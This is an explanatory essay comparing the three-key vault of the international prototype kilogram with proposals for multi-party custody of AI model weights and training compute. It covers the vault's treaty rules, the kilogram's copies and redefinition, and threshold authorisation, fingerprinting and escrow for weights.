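# The three keys of the kilogram vault as a model for shared custody of AI model weights and training compute

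## What does it mean to put an AI model under several keys?

From 1889 until 20 May 2019, one cylinder of platinum and iridium defined the kilogram. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), a treaty body near Paris, gives those dates in *International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK)* and keeps the cylinder in a vault that opens only when three officials each bring a key. Some researchers want comparable protection for the most capable AI models, so that no person, company or government could access one alone. For the vault's arrangement to work as a design for that, it would have to control both access to a finished model and the start of the long computation that produces a new one.

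### Weights, compute and copies

The kind of AI model behind today's chatbots is mainly a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. A developer produces the weights by running a huge collection of text and other data through a program that adjusts the numbers step by step to improve the model's predictions. Training compute refers to the specialised chips that do this work and the calculations they perform. Once training ends, anyone with a readable copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

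Weights cost far more to produce than to run. RAND (2024), a research organisation that interviewed 32 security and AI experts about protecting weights, gives figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Training would have taken a single graphics chip an estimated several thousand years, and reportedly cost $78 million. Running the finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would pay only to run the model. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, but RAND's researchers think an attacker might infer it from the weights themselves. The limits a developer places on its customers do not bind someone who runs a private copy.

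Chips are easier to control than files. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large-scale training often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Outsiders can detect such a site, and a supplier can refuse to sell to it. A trained model is easy to share, and one person's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's. Keys on the chips could therefore prevent a model from being trained, while keys on the weights have to protect something that is easy to copy.

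A file of model weights differs most from the metal cylinder when it is stolen. Taking the cylinder would leave an empty place in the vault, but copying weights leaves the original in place and working, so the owner may have no sign that a second copy exists. According to RAND, most of the long-running intrusions that security experts call advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years. The owner also can't make leaked weights secret again. RAND counts at least one and perhaps two permanent leaks of models that were then among the world's best, citing press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

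The weights of leading models run to terabytes, and RAND's researchers expect that size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or stop. But a lock on the weights works only if it covers every readable copy, and RAND lists forgotten, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways an attacker could get in. The kilogram's keepers had an easier task here, because a copy of the cylinder did not define the kilogram.

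### Keeping, using and deciding

"Custody" covers several powers that different parties can hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* sets out the eleven standard parts of ownership that the legal scholar A. M. Honoré listed in 1961. They include the rights to possess a thing (to have exclusive physical control of it), to use it, and to manage it (to decide who may use it and how). With an AI model, these powers are often divided. A data-centre company may own the machines that store the weights. Customers use the model over the internet but never hold the file. The developer's management decides who gets an account. The kilogram's rules also divide these powers between the BIPM, which keeps the cylinder, and its supervising committee, the CIPM, which controls access.

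An incident in April 2026 shows why controlling a model's weights is different from controlling its use. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group had gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to 40 companies. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location using information from an earlier leak. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating. Despite the headline, the article describes people using the model and doesn't mention copied weights. Control over who could use Mythos had failed, even if the weights were still secure. Requiring three keys to open the weight file would probably not have stopped the group, since its members didn't need to open it.

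Heavy use of a model can also come close to possessing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning from US agencies that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in this way. Distillation needs only the answers, so locking the weights does not prevent it.

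*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an outside body must release a key before the developer can deploy or transfer the model. The outside body has no say over what the developer does with the model inside the laboratory, and the paper acknowledges that the scheme does not prevent internal misuse.

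Commercial models have to be online almost constantly, as RAND assumes, and no panel of officials could approve every customer's question. Shared approval is better suited to rarer acts, such as copying the weights, moving them to another site, admitting a new class of users or starting a training run. Most uses do not require free access to the full weights, so a restricted interface can provide answers while the weights stay locked.

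### Locks, thresholds and vetoes

Multi-party authorisation is a rule that an action goes ahead only if a set number of separate parties approve it. Each party whose approval counts is a key holder, whether they approve with a metal key, a password or a signature.

The most familiar example is the bank deposit box. According to a Locksmith Ledger guide for beginners, its lock is two locks in one housing that share a bolt. The bank's vault custodian inserts a "guard key", which works one side of every box in the bank, and leaves it turned. The bolt moves only when the renter then turns a second key. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, calls this dual control in *I am missing items from my safe deposit box*.

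The renter's veto has exceptions, though. A bank may open a box without the renter's permission after a court order or a search warrant, when the rent is overdue, or when the branch closes. The OCC recommends dual control in these cases too, and state law may require it. If the renter has lost the key, a locksmith can force the door, which ruins the lock. The protection therefore depends on both the lock and the rules for opening a box without one of the keys. The same would be true for an AI model whose key holder dies, resigns or refuses to answer.

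A second key holder must also understand the task. The US standards agency NIST defines *dual authorization* as requiring at least two authorised persons, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. A custodian who turns the guard key for anyone who asks adds little more than a short delay. The need for understanding is demanding for AI because, as Sastry and colleagues note, people who vote on a training run must know its relevant features, some of which the developer will regard as trade secrets.

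A threshold rule can require fewer approvals than there are key holders. It is written k-of-n, meaning that any k of the n holders are enough. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives the example of a company that requires signatures from any three of its executives on each cheque. A dishonest executive would need two accomplices, but the company can still pay its bills when someone is on holiday.

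Such rules are hard to enforce with ordinary locks. Shamir quotes a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open. No two groups can share that lock, because together they would number at least six people and still be unable to open the cabinet. There are 462 ways to choose five people out of eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist needs a key to the lock for every group that excludes him or her, which comes to 252 keys. Shamir's mathematical solution splits a secret number, such as the combination of a safe, into n pieces, so that any k pieces reveal the number and k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

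A threshold fixes two quantities at once. Misuse takes k dishonest holders, and blocking an action takes n − k + 1 refusals.

| Arrangement | Rule | Holders who must collude | Refusals that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit box | 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Kilogram vault | 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |
| Company cheques, five executives | 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| Eleven scientists | 6-of-11 | 6 | 6 |

When k equals n, as at the kilogram vault, every holder has a veto. Shamir warned that among people with conflicting interests this power "can paralyze the activities of the group". He recommended choosing k and n so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless defines "shared model governance" as spreading control over a model so that it can be trained or used only if all parties agree. It suggests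 this might suit state-backed institutes from several countries that want to build a model together.

### Three dangers

Shared approval is a response to three dangers, and the choice of key holders depends on which of them is in view.

One danger is theft by outsiders. RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, ranging from a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. Attackers have already used the great majority of them against real targets. Having several key holders helps when the attack works through a person, because one stolen password or bribed engineer is no longer enough. It helps much less when the attacker bypasses the key holders, for example through a flaw in the software that checks their approvals.

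The second danger is misuse by an insider. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many people have access to a large model's weights because building it takes many teams. Its first remedy is "least privilege", which means giving people access only if they need it and only for as long as they do. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires dual authorisation for operations on weights and on the cryptographic keys that protect them, on the grounds that private companies have limited ability to vet staff against sophisticated adversaries. Under the NIST guidance it adopts, organisations should also consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, and consider what happens when an emergency calls for immediate action.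 Anthropic also has a two-party rule for access to weights.

Two employees of one company can check each other in this way, but not the company itself, because both answer to the same management, which can instruct them, replace them or change the rule. Their keys therefore do not protect against the third danger, a reckless or self-serving decision by the company or state in charge. If a board decides to rush a hazardous model into training, or a government decides to turn one against its opponents, the staff who give the required approvals are carrying out that decision. Only a key holder who can refuse without losing the key offers any protection against this danger. For the same reason, a company and a regulator in one country may count as a single party if the danger is that country's government.

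Sastry and colleagues come closest to addressing this danger. They propose dividing control over the "start switch" for large training runs, so that chips would begin work only after all the required parties had signed off cryptographically. Those parties might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. This would make it harder for a lone actor to impose enormous risks on everyone else. They also give the main argument against the idea, which is that each veto holder gains great power over technical progress, and well-meant vetoes have blocked desirable projects in other fields. They call the idea speculative and think that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

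Their precedent for the switch is the permissive action link, a device that keeps a nuclear weapon locked until several authorised people act together. That choice is typical. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. No published AI proposal seems to take the kilogram vault, or the treaty behind it, as its model, so the comparison is an analytical exercise. Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands. AI is even less like a metal cylinder. Hatz answers that a precedent can be useful without a close likeness, because working out why a successful arrangement would fail for AI is instructive.

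## How are the three keys to the kilogram vault held and used?

The three-key rule comes from the Metre Convention, a treaty that 17 countries signed in Paris on 20 May 1875. The Convention created the BIPM to look after the new standards and compare other weights and measures with them. It put the BIPM under the CIPM, a committee whose members must all come from different states, and put the committee under a General Conference in which each member state has one vote. The Regulations annexed to the treaty, which have the same legal force as the treaty itself, contain the details of custody.

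### The rules of access

Article 8 of the Convention requires the international prototypes of the metre and the kilogram to stay at the BIPM with their official copies, and gives only the committee access to them. Article 18 of the Regulations names the three key holders as the director of the Archives of France, the chairman of the committee (now called its president) and the director of the BIPM. The US Metric Association reprints an English translation of the 1875 text.

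Article 18 also restricts the BIPM's director, who may enter the vault only if the committee has passed a resolution and two of its members are present. For everyday comparisons, the BIPM must use standards of the same class as the national prototypes instead of the international prototype. The director runs the building and appoints most of the staff, so these rules bind the person with the best opportunity to misuse the cylinder. AI developers have the same reason to restrict employees who work with model weights every day.

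The states relaxed one of the rules in 1921. The text now in force, the BIPM's *Convention du Mètre et Règlement Annexe*, requires only one committee member to accompany the director. The president is a member, so a president who brings the second key in person meets this requirement. Under the 1875 rule, a visit by all three key holders needed a fourth person.

### A majority decides

Opening the vault takes all three keys, but the committee needs only a majority vote to let the director in, and the president breaks ties. At least half of the 18 members must be present, and the director also votes. If nine members and the director all vote, with no proxy votes from absent members, five votes including the president's are enough. Between meetings, the committee can decide by letter as long as every member has had the chance to give an opinion.

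The president and the director therefore help make the decision and hold two of the keys needed to carry it out. The director of the Archives holds the third key but has no vote.

Each of the three holders can physically block an opening. It is less clear whether any of them may lawfully do so, but the treaty doesn't seem to give them that right. Article 18 lists no grounds for refusal and no procedure for handling one. The BIPM (2018) points out in its compendium of rules and practices that member states must carry out the Convention in good faith, so a French official who kept the vault shut against a valid resolution would arguably put France in breach of it.

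A key holder is therefore more a witness than a judge. He or she needs to know that the committee has passed a resolution, and can then watch what the visitors do. Key holders would have a much more demanding role under the proposals for a shared "start switch" on large training runs, because they would have to judge whether a run should go ahead. Under the Metre Convention, the committee makes that kind of judgement, so copying the three locks would not settle who should decide about an AI model or by what majority.

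### How independent are the holders?

Article 10 of the 1875 Regulations requires the committee's chairman, its secretary and the BIPM's director to come from different countries. The rule doesn't cover the third key holder, who is always a French official. The chairman or the director could lawfully be French too, which would put two of the three keys in French hands. Nationality is only a rough guide to government control, though, since a French scientist at the BIPM does not work for the French government.

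The CIPM elects two of the key holders, its own president and the BIPM's director, whom it chooses by secret ballot under Article 17. According to the CIPM's *Procès-verbaux de la 114e session* (2025), it approved its candidate for the next director in March 2025 with 18 votes in favour and one abstention. The CIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* (2026) lists Annette Koo as the new director and W. Louw of South Africa as president.

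The Regulations make it hard to replace a key holder quickly. The committee must wait three months after telling all its members about a vacancy before it can elect or appoint anyone. That would slow a majority that wanted a more obliging president, but it could also leave a key without a regular holder for months after a death or resignation, because the Regulations name no deputies.

The General Conference formally elects the committee, but in practice the committee has helped choose its own members, who then choose two of the key holders. In the CIPM's *Session III of the 114th meeting* (2025), P. Richard, who chaired its governance subcommittee, said that the committee had always actively managed its own election, which he called poor governance because of the potential conflicts of interest. He also cited a 2023 judgment by the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which described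 the election process in use since 2014 as "indisputably irregular".

Of the three keyholders, only the director of the Archives is independent of the committee. The Convention gives neither the committee nor the other states a say in who holds that post. The French key is the only outside check on misuse of the cylinder by the committee, while the keys held by the committee's president and the bureau's director are the check on misuse by France. The three keys therefore represent at most two independent parties, the committee and the host state.

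The member states own the prototypes jointly, but as states they hold no key. There were 64 member states in October 2025, and the committee has 18 seats, so 46 of them had no national on it. The other 18 cannot treat their nationals on the committee as their agents. Louw reminded his colleagues in March 2025 that they were elected as independent individuals to represent all the member states and had to stay neutral on geopolitics.

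A state that distrusts the vault's keepers can vote at the General Conference, which must meet at least once every six years. It can also leave the Convention with a year's notice, but it then gives up its ownership share in the prototypes. Neither step would stop an opening planned for the following week. The Metre Convention has never given its members a veto over openings, so a government that wanted a veto over the use of a powerful AI model held abroad would need a stronger power than the Convention provides.

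### The opening of 13 October 2010

Crease (2010), in *Au revoir, kilogram*, gives an eyewitness account of one of the yearly inspections, held in the basement of the BIPM's main laboratory building during the committee's annual meeting. Two of the key holders, the director, Andrew Wallard from the UK, and the committee's president, Ernst Göbel from Germany, were about to retire. The third, Claire Béchu of the French Archives, arrived an hour late because a strike had snarled traffic.

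Once all three were there, the inspection went as follows:

1. The holders opened the vault's three locks with three antique keys.
2. They unlocked a safe inside the vault.
3. They inspected the cylinder, which stood in air under three bell jars. Committee members, BIPM staff and a few invited guests squeezed down a narrow staircase to see it and take photographs.
4. The holders recorded the temperature and the relative humidity.
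5. They signed a document stating that they had verified the presence of the international prototype and its official copies.
6. They secured the safe, shut the vault door and locked it with the three keys.

The visitors then went on to a champagne reception in the garden.

Béchu's delay shows how easily one absence can hold up an opening that needs every key. The committee lost an hour, and losing a day or a week would hardly have mattered more, because no laboratory was waiting for the cylinder. An AI company that needed to move its weights out of a compromised data centre could not treat a delay so lightly.

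The signed record confirms only that the cylinders were there. Someone looking at a cylinder can't tell whether it has lost or gained a few millionths of a gram, which only weighing it against other standards can reveal. Checking that a metal object is still in place is useful, but the same check would show very little about a file of model weights, because a thief would copy the file and leave the original there.

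### Visits since 2019

The custom has continued since May 2019, when a new definition of the kilogram ended the cylinder's official role. According to the CIPM's *Procès-verbaux des séances de la troisième partie de la 113e session* (2024), the committee's president, the BIPM's director and a representative of the head of the National Archives visited the vault on 14 October 2024. The minutes list a formal record of the visit as an annex.

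Sending a representative is a practical solution when a key holder is absent. The Regulations specify who must possess each key, but they don't require the holder to turn it in person. However, this means more people handle the key, and the other two holders have to trust the Archives' choice of representative. For an AI model, the rules would need to specify who may act for a key holder and how the other holders can check that person's authority.

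The table of contents of the CIPM's 2025 report covers sessions in March, June and October but lists no visit to the vault, whereas the visit had its own agenda item in October 2024. The table of contents for March 2026 doesn't list a visit either, but this is weaker evidence because the 2010 and 2024 visits both took place in October. The committee may have skipped the 2025 visit or left it out of the minutes.

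Skipping a year's inspection would not have broken the treaty, because the Regulations don't require a yearly one. They limit who may enter the vault and require the committee to supervise the safekeeping of the prototypes. The BIPM still describes access to the former standard as under the committee's strict supervision.

### How rarely the cylinder left the vault

The cylinder was inspected much more often than it was used. *Le nettoyage-lavage des prototypes du kilogramme au BIPM* (Girard, 1990) lists the years in which the BIPM had used the international prototype up to then. The table adds the final campaign before the change of definition.

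| Dates | Why the BIPM used the prototype |
|---|---|
| 1888 | To calibrate the first national prototypes |
| 1939 | To begin the second check of the national prototypes, which war interrupted |
| 1946 | To resume that check |
| 1988–1992 | To carry out the third check of the national prototypes |
| 2013–2014 | To recalibrate the BIPM's own standards before the new definition |

The table omits the first check of national prototypes, made between 1899 and 1910, because the BIPM compared a small number of them without taking the international prototype out of the vault. The international prototype stayed unused until 1939, 51 years after its first use. After the work of 1946, it went unused for another 42 years.

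If the holders had inspected the cylinder every year from 1889 to 2019, they would have opened the vault about 130 times. The true number is probably lower, since war must have disrupted the routine, but most openings were clearly for inspection.

The cylinder could stay locked away because other cylinders were used for daily work. Handling it was also risky. To clean a prototype, BIPM staff rub it quite hard with chamois leather soaked in alcohol and ether, then wash it with a jet of steam for about 50 minutes. Girard reports that the international prototype and three others gained about one microgram a month in the first three or four months after cleaning in 1989. At that level of precision, it was safest to leave the cylinder alone, so the slow procedure for reaching it did no harm.

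The same procedure would suit an archived AI model that nobody was running, but not a commercial model that has to stay online.

### War and the host state

The international prototype was not measured between 1888 and 1939, a period that included the First World War. The comparisons begun in 1939 had already given unexpected results when the Second World War stopped them. BIPM staff used the interruption to study how best to clean the standards. In 1946 they cleaned and washed the prototype, and compared it again with its official copies and the BIPM's working standards.

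When delegates from 18 countries came to see the standards at the first postwar conference, TIME reported that the vault had lain "undisturbed through nine stormy years". This conflicts with the weighings of 1946. Girard's date is more reliable because it comes from the BIPM's own technical history and fits a detailed account of the work done that year.

Germany occupied Paris from 1940 to 1944, so a foreign army controlled the area around the vault. Neither Girard nor TIME mentions any attempt by the occupiers to open it, but this is weak evidence that none was made, since neither was writing about security. If the occupiers did leave the cylinder alone, the locks were probably not the reason, because an army can force a door or threaten the keyholders.

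France could have done the same in peacetime. The obstacles were mostly legal. The Convention places the BIPM under the exclusive direction and supervision of the committee, and a 1969 agreement between France and the committee covers the BIPM's headquarters and its privileges and immunities on French territory. Such agreements commonly forbid the host country's police to enter without consent.

Physical protection was much weaker. TIME described a tiny vault three storeys underground, surrounded by tons of reinforced concrete, which would delay a burglar but not a government with time and equipment. The Regulations provide lodgings for watchmen but no international guard. The Convention sets no penalty for a state that breaks the custody rules, and it names no court to hear a complaint. The BIPM also relied on France for its money, because member states paid their contributions through the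 French foreign ministry into a public financial institution in Paris.

France had little reason to break in, however. The cylinder was valuable as a standard because other countries accepted it, and seizing it would have destroyed that acceptance and caused a diplomatic scandal. The other members could have agreed on a different standard based on the calibrated cylinders they already had.

The vault is least reassuring as a model for AI on this point. A government that seized a powerful model's weights and the computers to run it could use the model without anyone else's approval, so the host state of a shared AI facility would have a motive for seizure that France never had. Legal promises were enough to protect the kilogram, but they would be tested much harder at an AI facility, and three locks on a door would add little to them.

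### What the keys protected

Nobody had much to gain by stealing the cylinder, so the keys mainly protected it against damage, tampering and doubts about its condition. A careless visitor could damage it, or a scientist overeager to take one more measurement. Casual access was almost impossible because it required a committee resolution, an accompanying member and two other key holders.

Until 2019, the cylinder's mass was one kilogram by definition. If someone had filed a little metal off it, its mass would still have been exactly one kilogram, but the mass of every other object, expressed in kilograms, would have increased slightly. The people responsible for the standard could have caused this by accident or on purpose, so the rules applied to them too.

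Doubt about the cylinder could do harm even if nobody had touched it. Most member states had no one present when the vault was opened and had to trust a standard they could not inspect. The signed record showed that a French archivist, the committee's president and the BIPM's director had been there together. A director acting alone might have been just as careful, but other countries would have had only the director's word for it.

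## What were the copies of the kilogram for, and could copies of model weights do the same?

Popular accounts of the metal kilogram often confuse its official copies with the national prototypes. The six official copies stay in the vault beside the international prototype, and BIPM staff weigh them against it to check whether anything has changed. The national prototypes went to member states, and each country used its own as its standard. The treaty's French text calls the official copies *témoins*, or "witnesses", and the English version in UK Treaty Series' *International Convention of October 6, 1921* (1923) keeps the French word in brackets.

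The official copies were useful for checking the original because they were rarely used for anything else. The national prototypes were in regular use so that nobody had to touch the original. Copies of model weights could serve some of the same purposes, but a copied file gives its holder far more than a copied cylinder did.

### The distribution of 1889

*The SI unit of mass* (Davis, 2003) traces the cylinders to the firm Johnson Matthey, which supplied an alloy of 90% platinum and 10% iridium. The first three came from a preliminary batch. The CIPM chose one of them as the international prototype because its mass matched that of the Kilogramme des Archives, a platinum cylinder that France had made at the end of the 18th century. The firm then supplied metal for 40 more. The makers adjusted each one to within one milligram of the international prototype and engraved a number on it. In 1889,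 member states drew lots for about 30 of them.

One milligram was a loose tolerance, but the makers thought a tighter one impractical, and the CGPM, the General Conference of member states, recorded that limit in its 1889 declaration. The looseness hardly mattered, because each cylinder came with a certificate stating how far its mass differed from the original's, with an uncertainty of about three micrograms (millionths of a gram). The American cylinder No. 20, for example, was 39 micrograms too light in 1889, and its owners allowed for the difference. Assigning the cylinders by lottery was fair as long as every state knew the error of the one it received.

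The BIPM then calibrated some of the official copies against the international prototype, and the national prototypes against those copies. Each country calibrated its own weights against its national prototype. To test whether travel would affect a cylinder, the BIPM's staff packed one in its case, took it to Marseille and back, and found a negligible change.

### A century of drift

Ten years after the distribution, the BIPM invited the states to send their cylinders back for checking. One was so damaged that it no longer met the one-milligram limit. Of the rest, only two had changed by as much as 50 micrograms. Charles Guillaume of the BIPM later extrapolated from the available results and concluded that the kilogram would be stable to within 10 micrograms for 10,000 years.

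Doubts arose much sooner, when the comparisons of 1939 gave the first hint that the international prototype itself might have lost some tens of micrograms. The second check of the national prototypes, which ended in 1954, found that four cylinders from 1889 had gained more than 30 micrograms for no apparent reason.

For the third check, the CGPM (1987) approved a plan to compare the international prototype with its official copies and the BIPM's working standards before calling in the national prototypes. Most of the official copies had gained about 50 micrograms relative to the original in a hundred years. Of the 27 other cylinders in the check, which were kept elsewhere, 22 had also become heavier relative to the original. Fifty micrograms is 50 billionths of a kilogram, too little to notice in a shop but enough to matter in a precision laboratory.

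Nobody could say which cylinders had changed, because a balance shows only the difference between two masses. If an official copy gains 50 micrograms relative to the original, the copy may have become heavier, the original may have become lighter, or both may have changed. If every cylinder gained the same amount, the balance would show no change.

Comparing the cylinders also failed to show which had changed. Most of the copies had gained mass relative to the original, which suggested that the original had lost mass, as the old Kilogramme des Archives had done, by about 430 micrograms in the 58 years to 1939. But the copies were made of the same alloy and had been treated similarly, so they could all have picked up the same contamination. Davis knew of no plausible mechanism for a steady gain by the copies or a steady loss by the original. The CIPM (1993) referred to the "fundamental impossibility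 of drawing definite conclusions" and recommended work towards a definition based on constants of nature.

When BIPM staff took the prototype out again for the campaign of 2013–2014, they found that the official copies had changed by only one microgram on average since the previous check, so the long drift had apparently stopped. But the BIPM's working standards had become lighter, and the kilogram it was passing on to national laboratories was off by 35 micrograms. For two decades, the staff had monitored the working standards mainly by comparing them with one another, which could not reveal a loss they all shared.

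The BIPM then reorganised its 12 working standards by how often it uses them (Stock and Davidson, 2026, *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*). It uses six for calibrations throughout the year. Staff check these six once a year against three others, and recalibrate those three every five years against the last three, which otherwise stay unused. Wear from handling shows up as a difference between the groups.

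### The kilogram without a vault

Since 20 May 2019, the kilogram has been defined in terms of the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. The constant's unit combines the kilogram, the metre and the second, and the metre and the second were already defined using the speed of light and the caesium atom. By giving the constant an exact value, 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds, the member states therefore fixed the size of the kilogram.

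Most laboratories that put the definition into practice use a Kibble balance, which works in two steps. In the first, a current *I* flows through a coil in a magnetic field, and the resulting force balances the weight of a mass *m* under gravitational acceleration *g*. The force depends on the magnetic field strength and the length of the wire, *BL*, so *mg = BLI*. *BL* is hard to measure accurately enough, so in the second step the operators move the coil through the field at speed *v* and measure the voltage this produces, *V = BLv*. Combining the two equations removes *BL* and leaves *m = VI/(gv)*. Quantum electrical standards tie the voltage and current to the Planck constant. A second method uses X-rays to work out how many atoms are in a nearly perfect silicon sphere, then adds up their masses.

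Stock, Davidson and Fang, in *Dissemination of the Kilogram Following Its Redefinition*, note that every national metrology institute can now, in principle, produce the kilogram for itself. The vault therefore no longer controls the unit. Filing metal off the international prototype would damage a historic object but would not change the kilogram. According to the CGPM (2018), the prototype's mass is now one kilogram only within a margin of uncertainty, like the measured mass of any other piece of metal.

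Independent laboratories still have to agree. In 2017, eight measurements of the Planck constant differed by more than their stated uncertainties could explain, so an advisory committee asked the institutes to use a shared "consensus value" until their results converged. In the latest round, described in the BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2026), ten institutes each measured one-kilogram standards by their own method and sent them to the BIPM for comparison.

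The new value comes from averaging the results of the last three rounds. The average was 14.9 micrograms below the kilogram that the BIPM maintains from the old prototype. Adopting it would have changed the previous value by 7.9 micrograms, but the rules allow the committee to limit each change to at most 5 micrograms. The table shows the resulting mass of the old prototype.

| In force from | Mass of the former international prototype | Standard uncertainty |
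|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 | 1 kg | 10 micrograms |
| 1 February 2021 | 1 kg − 2 micrograms | 20 micrograms |
| 1 March 2023 | 1 kg − 7 micrograms | 20 micrograms |
| 1 March 2026 | 1 kg − 12 micrograms | 20 micrograms |

The laboratories' results are getting closer together. The Canadian and German results differed by 50 micrograms in the 2021 round and by 28 in the latest.

The old cylinder also remains useful, because the institutes need a stable reference point for expressing their corrections. And many countries still depend on the BIPM, since only eight of its 64 member states had a laboratory in the latest round. According to its *Annual Review 2025*, the BIPM calibrated 23 mass standards for 13 national institutes during the year. The BIPM has kept much of its influence, but now by providing a service that others could in principle take over.

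### Backups and fingerprints

A spare copy protects against loss. If fire had destroyed the vault, it would probably have destroyed the official copies along with the original, but the BIPM could have recovered the unit from the calibrated cylinders in other countries. AI developers need backups for the same reason, and theirs are better because a digital copy can match the original exactly.

Each readable backup is another copy that someone could steal, though. A developer can reduce the risk by encrypting the backup and keeping the decryption key elsewhere. Whoever stores the encrypted file can then help the developer recover from a disaster but can't run the model. The developer must also protect the key against loss, since the backup is useless without it.

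Checking that a model hasn't changed doesn't require a second copy. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single number in the weights gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly demonstrated two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, and the fingerprint is far too short to reveal the weights.

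If a developer publishes a model's fingerprint on the day training ends, an auditor with access to the file can recompute it years later. If the files at two sites no longer match, comparing each with the published fingerprint shows whether one or both have changed, and which. A balance could not show this for the cylinders, because it measured only the difference between their masses.

A file's fingerprint is also more reliable than a label, because it is computed from the file's contents. The BIPM accidentally engraved the number 41 on prototype No. 8, which has been called "8(41)" ever since. If a copy of a file is mislabelled, anyone who checks its fingerprint can detect the error.

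The check can't detect theft, because copying a file doesn't alter it. It also can't show that the model was sound to begin with, so it would miss a hidden behaviour that an insider planted before the developer computed the fingerprint. A company could also show the auditor the approved file while serving customers from another, unless it used hardware that can prove which software it is running. Developers often change weights for legitimate reasons, such as further training or compressing the numbers to make the model cheaper to run. Each approved version therefore needs its own entry in a signed register, much as each cylinder needed its own certificate.

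### Copies for governments

A national prototype let a country measure mass without permission from Paris. Governments have a similar reason to want AI models on their own machines, since a foreign supplier, or the supplier's government, could cut off a service they rely on. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on export controls and national AI capability, advises states to prepare for this by keeping lawfully obtained copies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, along with the capacity to run them.

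A copy of the weights is of little use to a state without the machines to run it, just as a national prototype of the kilogram is of little use without a balance. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running the model on linked groups of at least 64 specialised chips.

Some governments already have priority over others when a model's weights are secret. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a US executive order that would give the US government a voluntary preview of "covered models" before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models are covered. Other governments may conclude that they need their own copies of the weights.

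The comparison with the kilogram fails here because a national prototype gave its owner no power over the original. A country that filed down its cylinder would have spoiled its own measurements until the next check. A government with a readable copy of the weights has the whole model. It can run the model in secret, train it further and pass it on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could strip them out and redistribute the model. A lawful recipient would have the same technical ability. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the related point that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

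Each copy also gives thieves another place to try. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has an independent 1% chance per year of having its copy stolen. With 30 sites, roughly the number of cylinders distributed in 1889, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Over ten years it is about 95%. Real sites would not be equally secure, and a competent thief would start with the weakest. A single theft would expose the model everywhere, whereas damage to a national prototype was mainly a problem for one country.

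This is why some researchers recommend the opposite policy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which considers how states could check one another's use of AI, points out that they would have to monitor every running copy of a model. It suggests confining the weights to the data centre that trained the model and perhaps a few others. These sites would need security that can withstand insiders and that another party can verify. Reaching that standard against the most capable states could take many years.

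### Proposals for shared ownership and escrow

The closest published plan to the distribution of 1889 is probably *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). In its proposed US-led partnership, allied states and companies would jointly acquire a large computing cluster and train a frontier model on it. Participants could then use the model over the internet, or the partnership could transfer the weights to a licensed body in each participating state. That body could adapt the model and offer access within its own country, which would reduce delays for local users. But the licence would have to stop the holder of one copy from interfering with anyone else's, which was physically impossible with copies of the kilogram.

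The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a group of "bridge powers" could feasibly build frontier models together, and that doing so is essential to their sovereignty. The owners of such a model would not each need a copy. The states that jointly own the international prototype have never divided it up, and the model could likewise stay in one or two places under rules that all the owners had accepted.

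Other proposals would give control to a single government. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed in October 2025 that the US government be able to run frontier AI on infrastructure free of the constraints of the large commercial cloud companies. The paper argues that a conflict like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon does not arise when the government controls the weights. That would be convenient for the government, but it would also remove a party able to refuse, and a three-key arrangement is meant to let each keyholder refuse.

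A neutral third party could hold a copy of the weights in escrow and release it only under agreed conditions. Software companies already deposit source code this way so that customers can maintain a product if its maker goes bankrupt. Escrow of weights could keep an important model available in the same situation. It would do little to restrain the developer, however, because the developer could keep using the original.

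*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could make its promises about AI credible by placing resources in escrow. It is unclear when the country should get its deposit back. A politically feasible deposit may also be small compared with the benefits of breaking the promise, and a state with powerful AI might be able to steal it back. The last two problems would be at least as serious if the promise were about the model itself.

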